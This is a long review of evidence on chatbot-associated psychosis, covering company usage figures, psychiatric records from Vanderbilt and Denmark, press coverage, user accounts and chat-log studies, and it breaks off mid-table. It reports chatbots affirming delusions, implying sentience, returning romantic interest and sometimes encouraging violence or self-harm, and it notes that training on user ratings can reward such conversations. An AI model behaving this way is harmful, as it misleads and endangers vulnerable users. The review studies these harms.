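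Claude's users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more approval than average in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Anthropic, people who had acted on Claude's advice and seemed to regret it gave lower ratings, but those who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. A company that trains on such ratings may therefore reward harmful conversations, much as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

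Among rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic could not establish why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters with Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations. Users may also submit fewer ordinary complaints as models make fewer simple mistakes, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

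The similarity between Anthropic's 0.076 percent and OpenAI's 0.07 percent is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, regardless of ChatGPT's replies, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, whether or not the person was ill. If Claude's users averaged ten conversations in the week, up to 0.76 percent of them could have had at least one severe conversation. The share could also be well below 0.076 percent if a few people had dozens of severe conversations each.

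### Psychiatric patients at Vanderbilt

Hospital records have the advantage that a clinician has met the patient. In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received psychiatric care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026. Among the patients whose notes contained these words, 73 had a diagnosis of psychosis.

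*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the study's preprint, describes how three raters read the notes and sorted the patients. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the symptoms of 28 people. Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not show that they had used a chatbot.

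The 0.013 percent figure is based on the 28 people in the first group. With so few cases, chance alone could have produced a count anywhere from about 19 to 40, or roughly 0.009 to 0.019 percent. The percentage is of everyone in psychiatric care, most of whom probably had no psychotic illness. The rate among patients with psychosis must be higher, but the published accounts don't give the total number of those patients.

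Of the 28 patients whose symptoms had worsened, 17 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 neutral users and 8 of 28 patients who only had delusions about AI. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, gives p-values of 0.006 and 0.03 for these differences, so chance alone would seldom produce gaps this large. The patients whose symptoms had worsened were also younger and more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. The groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric hospital stays, prescriptions or suicide attempts. Because the study tested many characteristics in small groups, the difference from patients who only had delusions about AI may well be due to chance, but the difference from neutral users is harder to dismiss.

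Sheffield told Psychiatric News Alert that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" because their experiences are new and confusing. A chatbot can supply an explanation at any time. But part of the difference could come from how chatbot use gets recorded. Clinicians take a fuller history when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, and worried relatives may mention the chatbot. A patient on a tenth admission may have used one just as much without anyone writing it down.

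Besides the 18 amplifier cases and the three catalyst cases, the raters found six in which the chatbot was the object of the delusion and one in which it was a coauthor. Seventeen patients were in a first episode, so at least 14 of them were outside the catalyst group. For example, a student who has been growing suspicious of his flatmates for months, and who then spends a week discussing them with a chatbot, may reach hospital with a first episode that the chatbot only amplified. The researchers made these judgements from notes that other people had written for other purposes, using a rating system that nobody had clinically validated.

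Twenty-four of the 28 patients came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up slightly more than half of the study, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if they had been spread evenly. The researchers point to GPT-4o's sycophancy. But chatbot use also grew over these years, and clinicians who had read about "AI psychosis" in 2025 were more likely to ask about it. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the search on the word "ChatGPT", so some of the other patients may have used a different company's chatbot. The timing fits an effect of GPT-4o but would look much the same without one.

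### Psychiatric patients in Denmark

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard did a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million people. They searched more than 10 million clinical notes from 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, generated with ChatGPT.

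The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read every note for signs of possible harm. They defined harm broadly, to include a chatbot feeding a delusion or manic state, or helping a patient count calories, check an obsessive worry or look up suicide methods. They agreed that there was possible harm in 38 patients.

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
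| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression, anxiety, ADHD symptoms, stress, other | 16 in total, fewer than 5 in each group |

Danish privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases or giving exact numbers for the smallest groups. Dependence on a chatbot has no category of its own and is not a recognised diagnosis, so clinicians have no standard way to record it. A dependent patient might appear under anxiety or "other", or not at all. Despite their faults, company data are for now the better source on how common dependence is.

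In the same notes, 32 patients had used a chatbot in ways that seemed constructive. Some wanted company when lonely, while others used it as a kind of talk therapy, to learn about their illness or to make sense of their symptoms. Another 20 had used one for practical tasks. Comparing these numbers with the 38 can't show whether chatbots do more good than harm, because clinicians record what bears on treatment, and a patient who felt less lonely after a chat may not have mentioned it. The judgement that a use seemed constructive also rests on the notes alone, and nobody followed these patients to find out whether they improved.

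The 38 Danish patients are 0.07 percent of the 53,974, but that figure covers every kind of harm. The 11 with delusions are 0.02 percent, which is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013 percent, allowing for chance. Two hospital systems in different countries, using different search terms, both found one or two recorded cases per 10,000 psychiatric patients. They used the same method, though, so they probably missed the same kinds of cases. The Danish researchers warn against reading their result as a rate of harm and add that they cannot know what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

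### Why the company and hospital figures differ

| Source | Who or what | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a week | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations | Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Vanderbilt | Psychiatric patients over about 40 months | Psychosis that chatbot use appeared to worsen | 0.013% |
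| Central Denmark | Psychiatric patients over about 33 months | Delusions with possible harm from a chatbot | 0.02% |

The Vanderbilt researchers required much more than OpenAI did before counting someone. A patient needed a diagnosis of psychosis, a note about a chatbot, and three raters' judgement that the chatbot had made things worse. OpenAI counts anyone whose messages suggest psychosis or mania. A man with long-standing schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about his voices and gets a sensible reply could count toward OpenAI's figure but would not be among Vanderbilt's 28 patients.

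Many cases probably never get into patient records. Clinicians in Denmark did not routinely ask about chatbots, and fewer than one patient in 400 had a note that mentioned one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25 to 50 percent of people use these chatbots for mental health, although some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. If a quarter of the Danish patients had done so, fewer than one in a hundred of them would have a note that mentioned a chatbot. Use was lower in 2022 and 2023, and much of it would not have been worth a note, but the gap is large enough to suggest that clinicians missed many cases.

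According to University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis*, Taylor, who treats people with psychosis, had not yet had a patient whose illness was triggered by a chatbot, but he had only just started asking his patients about their chatbot use. Torous had expected a wave of patients that never came, and he told the Harvard Gazette that people were not coming to hospital saying "AI caused this". Patients may not blame the chatbot, especially if they still believe what it told them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, reports that some patients tell a clinician that they use a chatbot but don't disclose what they say to it.

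*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests that clinicians ask which AI models patients use, how often, for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. Christensen reports that the Danish researchers also want staff to start asking patients about chatbot use. If they do, recorded cases will rise even if the true number stays the same. Aarhus University's *New research* already reports a clear increase in Danish patient notes about potentially harmful chatbot use, and some of that increase may come from greater awareness.

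Other people never reach a psychiatric service. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who go through "spiritual awakening" experiences that can profoundly destabilise them, although neither they nor others see the experiences as mental illness. For example, a man might leave his job to spread a revelation he developed with a chatbot and lose his savings without seeing a psychiatrist.

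Nobody knows how large the undercount is. The true rate among Vanderbilt's patients would be 0.13 percent if its notes captured one case in ten, or 1.3 percent if they captured one in a hundred. Some of the recorded cases may also be mistaken, since a rater reading a note can blame a chatbot for a decline that would have happened anyway.

### Would the rates be higher if chatbots caused psychosis in healthy people?

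Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and hospitals have recorded few cases of psychosis linked to them. Some researchers see this as a reason to doubt that chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic. Nielsen and Osler (2026), two philosophers who work on the experience of mental illness, argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that if chatbots could do so, "we might expect to see significantly higher rates of clinical incidents". They think it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems and that vulnerable people seek out more intense conversations. They leave open whether chatbots can induce psychosis in a healthy person, and they wrote before the Vanderbilt results appeared.

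The argument's strength depends on how often chatbots would have to cause psychosis before anyone noticed. The Danish study allows a rough test if we assume that half of the region's 1.4 million inhabitants used chatbots throughout the two and a half years between ChatGPT's launch and the end of the study, and that clinicians recorded the link in one case out of ten.

| If chatbots made this many healthy users psychotic each year | Cases in the region over 2.5 years | Cases in the notes |
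|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,750 | 175 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 175 | about 18 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 | about 2 |

The researchers found 11 patients with delusions and possible harm from a chatbot, and some of them were surely ill already. A yearly rate of one in 1,000 users would therefore be very hard to reconcile with the patient notes. One in 10,000 is doubtful but possible, because fewer people used chatbots in the early years and clinicians may have recorded less than a tenth of the cases. One in 100,000 could easily have gone unnoticed, yet among 800 million users it would amount to 8,000 people a year.

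A rare effect might also not be noticeable in the total number of people with psychosis, since that number varies from year to year for other reasons. Nielsen and Osler also hypothesize that many of the reported cases resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, which begins suddenly and often passes within days or weeks. If they are right, some people may recover before they see a psychiatrist, which would lower the rates the argument relies on.

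Individual cases count against the claim that chatbots never set off psychosis in someone without a history of it. Vanderbilt's raters put three patients in the catalyst group, and *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes another new-onset case. But any of these patients may have had an undetected vulnerability. Sarma, who coauthored that case report, told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, though "we don't know for sure". He and colleagues at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could at least show whether symptoms began before or after the heavy use.

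Nielsen and Osler also object to counting patients whose delusions involve AI as one group, because their illnesses may have little in common. A fear that the neighbours are spying, for example, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatments. Vanderbilt's 28 patients could be such a mixture, so the finding that 61 percent were in a first episode may not describe any single condition. The two philosophers are more worried about what they call "existential drift", a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and shared with others. It need not involve a delusion or amount to psychosis, so a search of patient records would miss most of it.

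Even if chatbots harm only people who are already vulnerable, they can still be a cause of the harm. Taylor compares a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts to other possible triggers of psychosis, such as a first experience with a strong drug or the end of a relationship. These also tend to affect people with an underlying vulnerability. A trigger harms someone who would otherwise have stayed well or become ill five years later. Many vulnerable people have no diagnosis and do not know they are at risk, so a warning addressed to people with a psychotic illness would not reach them.

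## What people who were harmed report, and what their chat logs contain

Case reports, personal accounts and donated chat logs give a better idea than company figures or patient records of what people and chatbots said to each other before the harm occurred. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people who already believed, or whose doctors or families believed, that a chatbot had contributed to the harm.

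### One clinical case in detail

Ms. A, as Pierre and colleagues call her, was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never had a psychotic or manic episode, and her case report lists a family history of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder but not psychosis. She understood well how language models work but had never used a chatbot.

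A woman started using GPT-4o after a stretch on call that left her 36 hours short of sleep. She asked it about mundane things, but also about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she grew more convinced that he had left a version of himself behind, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

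Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions resolved on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis and possible bipolar disorder.

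Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both of her earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, asked it for therapy and talked to it at length about a new relationship. Her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, responded to cariprazine and left after three days. She described a longstanding tendency to magical thinking and planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

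Pierre and colleagues argue both for and against the chatbot as a cause of Ms. A's delusions. The logs from before her first admission show ChatGPT helping to form the delusion, but the second episode arose largely without its encouragement. Before both episodes she had slept little, was taking a stimulant and was not taking an antipsychotic. Sleep loss is therefore a more likely trigger than the chatbot's flattery, which came before only one of the episodes. Even so, the chatbot may have given the first delusion its detail and confidence, and she also stayed up using it on the second night. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, considered the chatbot unlikely to be the sole cause, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

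Ms. A had no history of psychosis but had several risk factors for it, so she clearly counts as a catalyst case only under the looser of Torous's two definitions. Without the chat logs and a full medical history, she would have appeared to be a healthy professional who became psychotic after talking to a chatbot for two nights.

### Cases in the press

Most of the cases people have heard of come from news reports, which usually lack that kind of history. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, examined 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a codable outcome, 35 reported a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalization. Nineteen of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

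These numbers count articles rather than people. The average is two articles per case, but many newspapers can cover a death that leads to a lawsuit, while a hospital stay gets one local story. Forty-two of the articles mentioned a lawsuit. The search added to the skew because its extra queries included "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide", and the reviewers looked at only the first 100 results for each query.

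The chatbot appeared as a companion or friend in 39 of the 71 articles and as a romantic or sexual partner in 12. Together these make up 72 percent of the coverage, a much larger share than companionship has in ordinary chatbot use. The difference may reflect a real risk, but journalists also choose which cases to cover, and a romance with a chatbot is more newsworthy than a person who stopped sleeping while using one for work.

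The 71 articles contain little that would help a reader judge whether the chatbot caused the harm. Thirty-four relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one on police or medical records. In 38, the person's mental health history was missing or unclear. Only four mentioned any explanation other than the chatbot.

### 185 accounts from users and relatives

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, collects accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts from August 2025 to February 2026. People described their own experience in 95 accounts, and a relative, partner or friend described someone else's in the other 90. Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements.

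The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, or 55.1 percent. Grandiose beliefs, such as that they had made a historic discovery, were more common than beliefs about persecution, and almost half of the people with delusions thought the AI was conscious. The two initial raters agreed in only 71 percent of accounts on whether delusions were present, because short descriptions written from memory often don't show how firmly someone held a belief.

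In 50 of the 102 accounts involving delusions, the chatbot validated the person's beliefs. It may also have done so in the other 52, because the form for relatives didn't ask about the chatbot's replies and many relatives would not have seen them. Only three of the 185 accounts clearly described a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs.

Companionship was the most common reason for use, given in 37 of the 185 accounts (20.0 percent), but creative and leisure use was close behind at 36. The first-hand accounts are a better guide, because the form for relatives did not ask about reasons. In those, people could mention several reasons, and 34 percent mentioned creative or leisure use, 32 percent companionship and 31 percent emotional support. Most of the 185 accounts involved ChatGPT. Fifteen involved Character.AI and one involved Replika.

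Eleven people, or 5.9 percent, had an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. This figure is too low, because the form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people describing their own experience, 8.4 percent reported such a diagnosis, and 55 percent reported some psychiatric diagnosis. The accounts therefore suggest that psychiatric conditions were common among the people harmed, but that the harm was not limited to people with a known psychotic illness.

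First-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that they could almost describe different problems.

| Reported feature | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Suspected first episode of a new mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21% | 4% |

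People who have lost insight no longer recognise their beliefs as a symptom, so they are unlikely to fill in a form about being harmed. Relatives may also write mainly about the most severe cases. Part of the gap between relatives' reports and people's reports about themselves comes from the questions, since the form asked relatives directly whether the person had withdrawn from others. Relatives report compulsive use less often than the people affected do, probably because a husband can see that his wife is always on her phone but not that she has tried to stop.

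Thirty-nine people had been admitted to hospital, 31 had lost a job and four had died by suicide. Deaths make up about 2 percent of these accounts but more than half of the press articles with a coded outcome. Neither figure is the true proportion of deaths among people harmed, but the difference gives some idea of how strongly the press selects for cases that end in death.

Eighty-six accounts included a date for the start of the harm, most of them between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that GPT-4o's sycophantic update and ChatGPT's cross-chat memory both came out in April. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it can hardly explain harm that began in August. The dates may also cluster in this period because the form opened in August 2025 and people tend to report recent events.

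### The chat logs of 19 users

Chat logs record what each side wrote, while personal accounts depend on memory. Moore and colleagues collected logs through an online survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. They left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, which is why all 19 remaining users had delusional conversations. These users had 4,761 conversations, with a median length of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

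One user asked for career advice, drifted into talk of divinity and romance, and began planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. The chatbots often restated a user's idea, extended it, and then told the user how important it was. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Jared Moore, the study's first author, attributes this less to "the evil AI" than to training that makes models defer to users and keep conversations going, traits that are useful in an assistant.

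To measure such patterns, the researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might do. The codes cover sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusional content, the user's mental health, and talk of suicide or violence. The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code applied to each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

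The researchers checked 560 messages by hand, 20 per code, with three people judging each one. Gemini agreed with the human majority on 78 percent of them. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.57 between Gemini and the humans and 0.61 among the humans. Gemini's mistakes were mostly false alarms. People confirmed only 61 percent of the messages it had flagged, though this varied a great deal by code.

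| Code | Average share of messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
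| User expresses romantic interest | 6% | 9 of 12 |

The figure for claimed sentience seems reliable. On average, about one in five chatbot messages implied that the chatbot had feelings or consciousness, and all but one user's logs contained such messages. The figure for grand significance is probably much too high.

Sycophancy appeared in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages, according to the summary of the published paper by Moore and colleagues. The preprint's introduction puts it at more than 80 percent, but the published figure is the one to use. The category includes a lot of ordinary behaviour, such as encouraging users and restating what they said, which a good therapist also does. Sycophancy in the strict sense must therefore be less common.

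The preprint also gives two counts of users who expressed romantic interest, all 19 in one place and 15 in another. The published summary gives 15, which, according to the preprint's frequency table, is the number of users who sent at least five messages that Gemini flagged as romantic. The other four sent so few that one or two false alarms could account for them.

Three users account for 57 percent of all messages, and one of them for 31 percent, while the shortest log has 125 messages. The table gives each user equal weight so that the heaviest users don't dominate the percentages. If every message counts equally instead, the share of chatbot messages that express romantic interest rises from 9 to about 21 percent, because such messages are more common in the longest logs.

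### What a comparison group would add

Moore and colleagues had no chat logs from equally heavy GPT-4o users who stayed well, so we can't tell whether 65 percent is a high or low share of chatbot messages to affirm the user. If the share had also been 65 percent for 19 such users, affirmation could not explain why only one group came to harm, although it might still be dangerous for vulnerable people. A share of 30 percent among the users who stayed well would have given strong reason to suspect that affirmation contributed to the harm.

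The accounts from the Human Line Project have the same problem, but survey data can serve as a rough substitute for a comparison group. In Pew's survey, 8 percent of US chatbot users said they use chatbots for companionship and 20 percent for emotional support. Among people describing their own harm to the Human Line Project, the shares were 32 and 31 percent. Companionship is about four times as common in these accounts as among chatbot users generally, and emotional support about one and a half times as common. Companion use may carry extra risk, but there are two other possible explanations. Lonely people may be more likely both to seek a companion and to become ill, and people who feel betrayed by a companion may be especially likely to join a support group. The questions also differed, so the fourfold difference is mainly a reason to investigate further.

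These studies draw on overlapping groups of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Morrin and colleagues and Moore and colleagues both recruited through the Human Line Project, and some of Moore's participants had already appeared in the press. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who say they went through such spirals. Moore and colleagues report that many of their participants gave interviews for the Yang and Schoenwald project and that what they said matched their logs. This makes their accounts of events more credible but does not add new cases.

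Researchers can identify some failures from chat logs without a comparison group. A chatbot that encourages someone's plan to hurt another person has failed, whatever it does in other conversations. Researchers can also use logs to rule out some explanations. For instance, if a user first mentioned a delusion after weeks of claims from the chatbot, nobody could say that the chatbot had merely echoed an existing belief.

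### Do romantic messages make conversations longer?

Romantic messages, whether from the user or the chatbot, tended to have more than twice as many messages after them as other messages did. Moore and colleagues got this result from a regression of the form

log(messages remaining) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (1 if the message is romantic, otherwise 0) + *b*₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

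The ratio they report is *e* raised to the power *b*₁. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations.

The regression cannot show that romance keeps people talking, because it compares messages at the same relative position in conversations of different lengths. A message 90 percent of the way through a 1,000-message conversation has 100 messages after it, compared with 10 in a 100-message conversation. If the longer conversation turned romantic only at message 900, the regression would still associate romance with ten times as many remaining messages, even though the first 899 messages contained none. The result mostly means that romantic messages occur in long conversations.

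It also mixes differences between conversations with differences between people. The researchers adjusted their margins of error because each user contributed many messages, but the equation has no term for the user. If two or three people wrote a great deal and also had a romance with the chatbot, they alone could produce the result, even if their romantic chats were no longer than their other chats. This is a real possibility because romantic messages were concentrated among the heaviest users.

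Romantic messages could lengthen conversations, and long conversations could lead to romance. A woman who has just told a chatbot that she loves it, and been told the same, has a reason to keep talking. But one of the 19 users wrote a screenplay with the chatbot at great length, grew attached to a recurring character and fell in love after the chatbot produced love letters. Loneliness or the start of a manic episode might also cause both, by making someone write more and feel more intensely. A better test would follow a user's conversations from the first romantic message and compare them with the same user's unromantic conversations that had reached the same length. Randomly switching romantic replies on or off would be better still.

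The chatbots in the logs usually returned users' affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chance that the chatbot did so within the next three messages was about 89 percent, compared with about 52 percent for any three messages, as calculated from the published counts. The researchers describe the chatbot as "7.4x more likely" to express romantic interest after the user does, but 7.4 is a ratio of odds, and by these figures the probability less than doubles. The 52 percent baseline is probably too high, because the researchers assumed that romantic messages are spread evenly when in fact they cluster. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a single declaration, because it sets conversations that were already romantic against all the others.

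Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic interest in users or claim to be sentient. They answer the objection that this would spoil harmless fiction by citing one participant who began by writing fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. This case is a fair reason not to assume that fiction is safe, but it doesn't show how many people write romantic fiction with a chatbot and never confuse it with reality.

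### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, because the messages are sensitive. They confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressed thoughts of violence against others.

| Chatbot's response within a few messages | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
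| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for self-harm, pointed to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

At one point, the preprint also gives 17 percent as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violence. That is probably an error, since 17 percent is the share in which it discouraged violence, and the published summary keeps the 33.3 percent figure. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first, and endorsed revenge if he still wanted it afterwards.

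The 33.3 percent figure is still uncertain. The researchers checked all the users' violent messages by hand but not all the chatbot's replies, and in their sample, human reviewers confirmed only three of ten replies that Gemini had flagged as encouraging violence. If the same held for the replies to these 82 messages, the rate would be about 10 percent. The true rate may well be higher, because false alarms are probably more common in science-fiction talk than after a real threat. Only two users sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones. The percentages therefore describe a few people's conversations, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025, and are not a reliable guide to chatbots in general.

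One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. Several users had repeated crises during their chats, so Moore and colleagues doubt that giving people a crisis line number is always enough.

### How user and chatbot influence each other

Counting codes cannot show whether the user or the chatbot was leading, because each was responding to the other. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) went back to the logs of 19 users to find out whether the chatbots only echoed the users' delusions or also fed them.

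Their model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades. For the user's side, it can be written as

log-odds of a delusional user message = *a* + *b*₁ × (remaining push from the chatbot's messages) + *b*₂ × (remaining push from the user's own messages),

with a matching equation for the chatbot. This gives four pathways. Each has a strength, the *b*, and a half-life, which is the number of turns by the affected speaker after which half of a push has gone. If a new delusional message arrives before the last push has faded, the pushes add up.

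| Influence of | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on user | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The last column shows the researchers' averages, converted from log-odds. These figures reflect both how long each push lasted and how often new ones occurred.

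Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. Three turns later, about 1 percent of that effect remained, compared with 44 percent of the chatbot's effect on itself. The chatbot's own earlier messages were the largest influence overall, and for about a quarter of its messages they raised the odds of a delusional statement more than sevenfold. This is probably because a language model receives its earlier replies as part of the text it has to continue. If it has told a user that his theory overturns physics, that statement is part of the input for its next answer. In these logs, the chatbot's consistency with itself did more to keep a delusion going than sycophancy toward the user, which has been the focus of much of the public discussion.

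The evidence that chatbots influenced users is that the model fit the data far worse when refitted without the pathway from chatbot to user, by much more than chance would explain. The chatbot's past delusional messages therefore help predict the user's next one, even after accounting for the user's own past messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not establish cause, just as barometer readings help predict storms without causing them.

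A factor outside the model could explain the messages from both sides. As a manic episode builds over an evening, a man might write increasingly grandiose messages, and the chatbot, responding to each one, would seem to be leading him. A shared topic could have a similar effect, since a discussion of telepathy will produce flagged messages from both parties until one changes the subject. Labeling errors may add to the problem. Gemini saw the three preceding messages when it judged each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. People confirmed only 67 percent of the user messages flagged as delusional, but the model treats every label as correct.

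Mehta and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their results as consistent with a feedback loop. Because a chatbot's messages strongly influence its later ones, they suggest that safety testers, who usually check whether a chatbot avoids a harmful reply, also check whether it can recover after giving one. However, the model includes only messages that endorse delusions, so it can't estimate what happens when a chatbot disagrees with the user or corrects its own earlier claims.

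## How chatbots can strengthen false beliefs, in theory and in tests

The chat logs of harmed users fit a theory in which user and chatbot push each other further into a false belief. But logs can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently, so researchers have built mathematical models of the process and tested how chatbots respond to scripted, simulated and real delusional conversations. In these tests, the best recent chatbots seldom endorse a delusion, while others still do so often.

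### The proposed feedback loop

Most accounts of how chatbots strengthen false beliefs begin with ordinary use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes a typical progression from harmless everyday chats to unusual beliefs, which the chatbot affirms and amplifies. For example, a man might ask about train times and mention that the delays seem to follow a pattern, and the chatbot might call this a sharp observation.

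That validation may persuade him more than it should. A person's confidence is usually some guide to how much they know, but Dohnány and colleagues point out that chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. Users also tend to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

The chatbot then suggests that the delays could be a code and offers a way to read it. Because the man didn't think of the code himself, it looks to him like independent support, although the chatbot only extended what he had said. Hamilton Morrin and his co-authors, writing in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, call this "delusion co-creation".

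Memory lets the idea keep influencing the chatbot's replies. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, note that the first version of ChatGPT could draw on only about 3,000 words, so it would soon have lost any earlier talk of a code. Some current models can take in more than a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and memory features add material from earlier chats. Once most of that text treats the code as real, the replies tend to do so too.

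Finally, the man withdraws from people who would disagree. His wife and friends haven't followed the months of analysis, so their doubts seem to him less informed than the chatbot's agreement. Dohnány and colleagues add that people with social anxiety may prefer a companion that can't reject them, and so lose chances to test their ideas on others. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

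The evidence for these steps is uneven. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user worried about an event at work and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. However, the researchers had given the chatbot one of six personas, some designed to reinforce paranoia. The result shows that the loop can occur in text, but not that a person would respond as the simulated user did. Nobody has tested the last step, withdrawal from other people, in a comparable simulation.

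### How ten empty compliments can make a belief seem certain

A reply is evidence for a belief only if the chatbot would be more likely to give it when the belief is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, expresses this in odds:

odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of the reply if the belief is true ÷ chance of the reply if it is false).

Suppose the man thinks there is a 1 percent chance the delays are a code, which is odds of 1 to 99. The chatbot agrees with him ten times, and each time he wrongly treats its agreement as twice as likely if the code is real than if it isn't. Each reply doubles his odds, so after ten replies they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91 percent.

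| Agreeing replies | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
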